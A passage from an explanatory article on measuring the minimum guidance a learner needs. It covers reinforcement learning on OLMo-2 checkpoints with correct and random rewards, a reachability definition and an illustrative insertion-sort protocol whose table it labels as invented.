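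Qu and colleagues also warn that a problem can look hard only because the model reaches the length limit before it finishes. They found that training on such problems is often easy because the model learns to write shorter solutions. They therefore allowed up to 32,000 tokens per attempt when selecting hard problems.

Success from a prefix also does not show that the model will learn to solve the problem without it, so that needs to be tested separately.

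### Testing what a model is ready to learn

Mao and colleagues kept the training the same and varied how prepared the model was. They used OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter language model whose developers published saved copies from throughout its training. Starting from each of 37 copies, they ran 500 updates of reinforcement learning on arithmetic word problems, with four attempts at one problem per update. The reward depended on the answer in some runs and was decided by a coin flip in others.

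The table shows the range of final accuracies on 200 new problems for four runs with correct rewards and eight with random ones. "Mid-training" is a later stage that used a more selective mixture of data.

| Text processed before the experiment | Accuracy at the start | Correct rewards | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion tokens | 0.5% | 0–2% | 0–2% |
| 462 billion | 3.5% | 3.5–8.5% | 0–4.5% |
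| 839 billion | 3.5% | 16.5–55% | 1.5–4% |
| 3,896 billion | 2.5% | 61.5–90.5% | 2–13% |
| 5 billion more, in mid-training | 13.5% | 98.5–100% | 2.5–77.5% |
| 50 billion more, in mid-training | 20.5% | 99–100% | 0–23.5% |

Two copies that both started at 3.5% responded very differently to correct rewards, so a model's current score can be a poor predictor of how much help it needs. With a target of 50% accuracy, all four runs of the copy at 3,896 billion tokens passed. A reward for the right answer doesn't count as guidance here, so the least sufficient guidance for that copy may be zero. But four successes out of four are also consistent with a true success rate as low as about 40%.

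Random rewards can help because the updates reinforce some of the model's own responses, and by luck these can include useful behaviour that the model already had but rarely used. The rewards carry no information about which answers are right, and Mao and colleagues prove that changing the definition of a right answer would not change the course of such training.

They call the amount that training can achieve reachability, and define it as the highest expected score over all permitted training procedures:

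$$\text{Reach}_B(\theta_0)=\sup_{A}\ \mathbb{E}_U\big[J(A_B(\theta_0;U))\big]$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the starting model, A is a training procedure with budget B, U is the randomness in training, and J is the score after training. They also define the probability that a procedure reaches a target score, which is closer to what least sufficient guidance requires. After 5 billion tokens of mid-training, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, but the gain came from four of the eight runs, and the others improved little or got worse.

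A run can also reach a target score and later fall below it. Across all the mid-training copies, 35 of 96 runs with random rewards scored at least 50% at some scheduled test, but only 15 did so at the end.

These results depend considerably on how Mao and colleagues extracted answers. Their main method accepted a correct number even without the requested answer line. When they required that line, all 15 successful runs fell below 50%. When they instead ignored everything after the model began to invent a new question, the starting score of the 3,896-billion-token copy rose from 2.5% to 41.5%. Some of the apparent readiness to learn arithmetic may therefore be readiness to change how answers are written.

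The prompt can also help when the reward does not. Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. Accuracy on real questions rose or fell by more than ten points in 16 of 32 runs. When the whole prompt was random, accuracy never changed that much.

A related test uses supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions with every number hidden, so the model sees their wording and structure but none of the arithmetic. Complete solutions began to help at earlier copies of the model, while solutions without numbers helped most at later ones. This suggests that a better-prepared model can fill in more of the method itself, but the comparison supports only the order in which the two kinds of solution helped. Mao and colleagues recovered the fine-tuning scores from an older graph, without results for individual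 runs, and have not established that the training budgets matched those of the reinforcement learning.

### A worked protocol

Suppose an experimenter wants to know how many demonstrations an agent needs to learn insertion sort. The agent sorts by swapping neighbouring numbers, and it earns a reward whenever it ends with a sorted list. The experiment has six steps:

1. Fix the agent's design, its starting knowledge and the mixture of lists it practises on.
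2. Choose several numbers of demonstrations, including zero.
3. Give every run the same total computation, so that time spent on demonstrations reduces the time for practice.
4. Repeat each condition 20 times with different random seeds and a different selection of demonstrations.
5. Decide when to stop training using separate validation lists, never the test lists.
6. Withdraw all guidance and test the final agent, as Torrey and Taylor did by pausing both advice and learning during evaluation.

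Each run undergoes three tests and passes a test if it succeeds on at least 95% of the lists. The test on familiar inputs is to sort new lists of 16 numbers, and the test on longer inputs is to sort lists of 64. The test of faithful execution is to make exactly the same swaps as insertion sort on 16-number lists for which other plausible methods would make different swaps.

**The figures in this table are invented.** They show how many of the 20 runs pass each test.

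| Demonstrations | Familiar inputs | Longer inputs | Faithful execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 19 | 5 | 0 |
| 30 | 20 | 12 | 2 |
| 100 | 20 | 20 | 6 |
| 300 | 20 | 20 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 20 | 19 |

The experimenter plots the share of runs that pass against the number of demonstrations, with one curve for each test. If the standard is 19 passes out of 20, the curves reach it at 10, 100 and 1,000 demonstrations. The true minima could be lower, because the experiment left gaps between the numbers it tried, such as the gap between 300 and 1,000. More runs at intermediate values, with new seeds, would narrow the range.

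An agent could produce results like these if it needed only a few demonstrations to start earning rewards but more to learn a method that works on lists of any length. Faithful execution would need the most demonstrations because any way of sorting earns the reward, so the agent could learn to use insertion sort in particular only from the demonstrations. Other learners may meet the standards in a different order. The original Neural Programmer-Interpreter, for example, copied its teacher's sorting steps but failed on much longer lists.

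Nineteen passes in 20 runs give a 95% confidence interval for the success rate of about 75% to almost 100%, so the experimenter can set q at 75% but not at 95%. Setting q at 90% by the same method would take 36 passes out of 36, and few published experiments come close to that. Mao and colleagues note that even eight failures in a row are consistent with a success rate of up to 37%.

### What distorts the measured minimum

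Earlier training can make the minimum guidance look small because the learner already knows most of the algorithm. OLMo-2's mid-training data included word problems similar to those in the experiment, which may be why random rewards began to work at that stage. Testing on new problems keeps a model from relying on remembered answers, but it can still be familiar with the method. An experimenter can reduce this effect by inventing an algorithm, or measure it by repeating the experiment on copies of a model saved before and after it trained on related material.

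Easy examples can act as a hidden curriculum. The addition experiments included sums of every length from one digit to ten, and Fox and colleagues made sure that every possible column of digits appeared at least once. Three full traces might not have been enough if all the sums had been long or some columns had been missing. The protocol above must therefore use the same mixture of lists in every condition, and the experimenter should repeat the measurement without the short lists.

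A learner's architecture can replace guidance, as the built-in record of calls did in the addition and building tasks. An experimenter should therefore report the learner's design along with the minimum guidance it needed. If one learner needs three traces to learn addition and another needs ten, those numbers reflect the learners' designs as well as the difficulty of addition.

Choosing the best result can also add hidden guidance. Mao and colleagues calculate that selecting one of eight trained models by its score supplies at most three bits of information about the right answers, because eight options need only three bits to label. Those three bits can still determine whether the chosen model succeeds or fails. If an experimenter picks the best run at each amount of guidance, the curve shows how much guidance the luckiest learner needed, and a typical learner may need much more.
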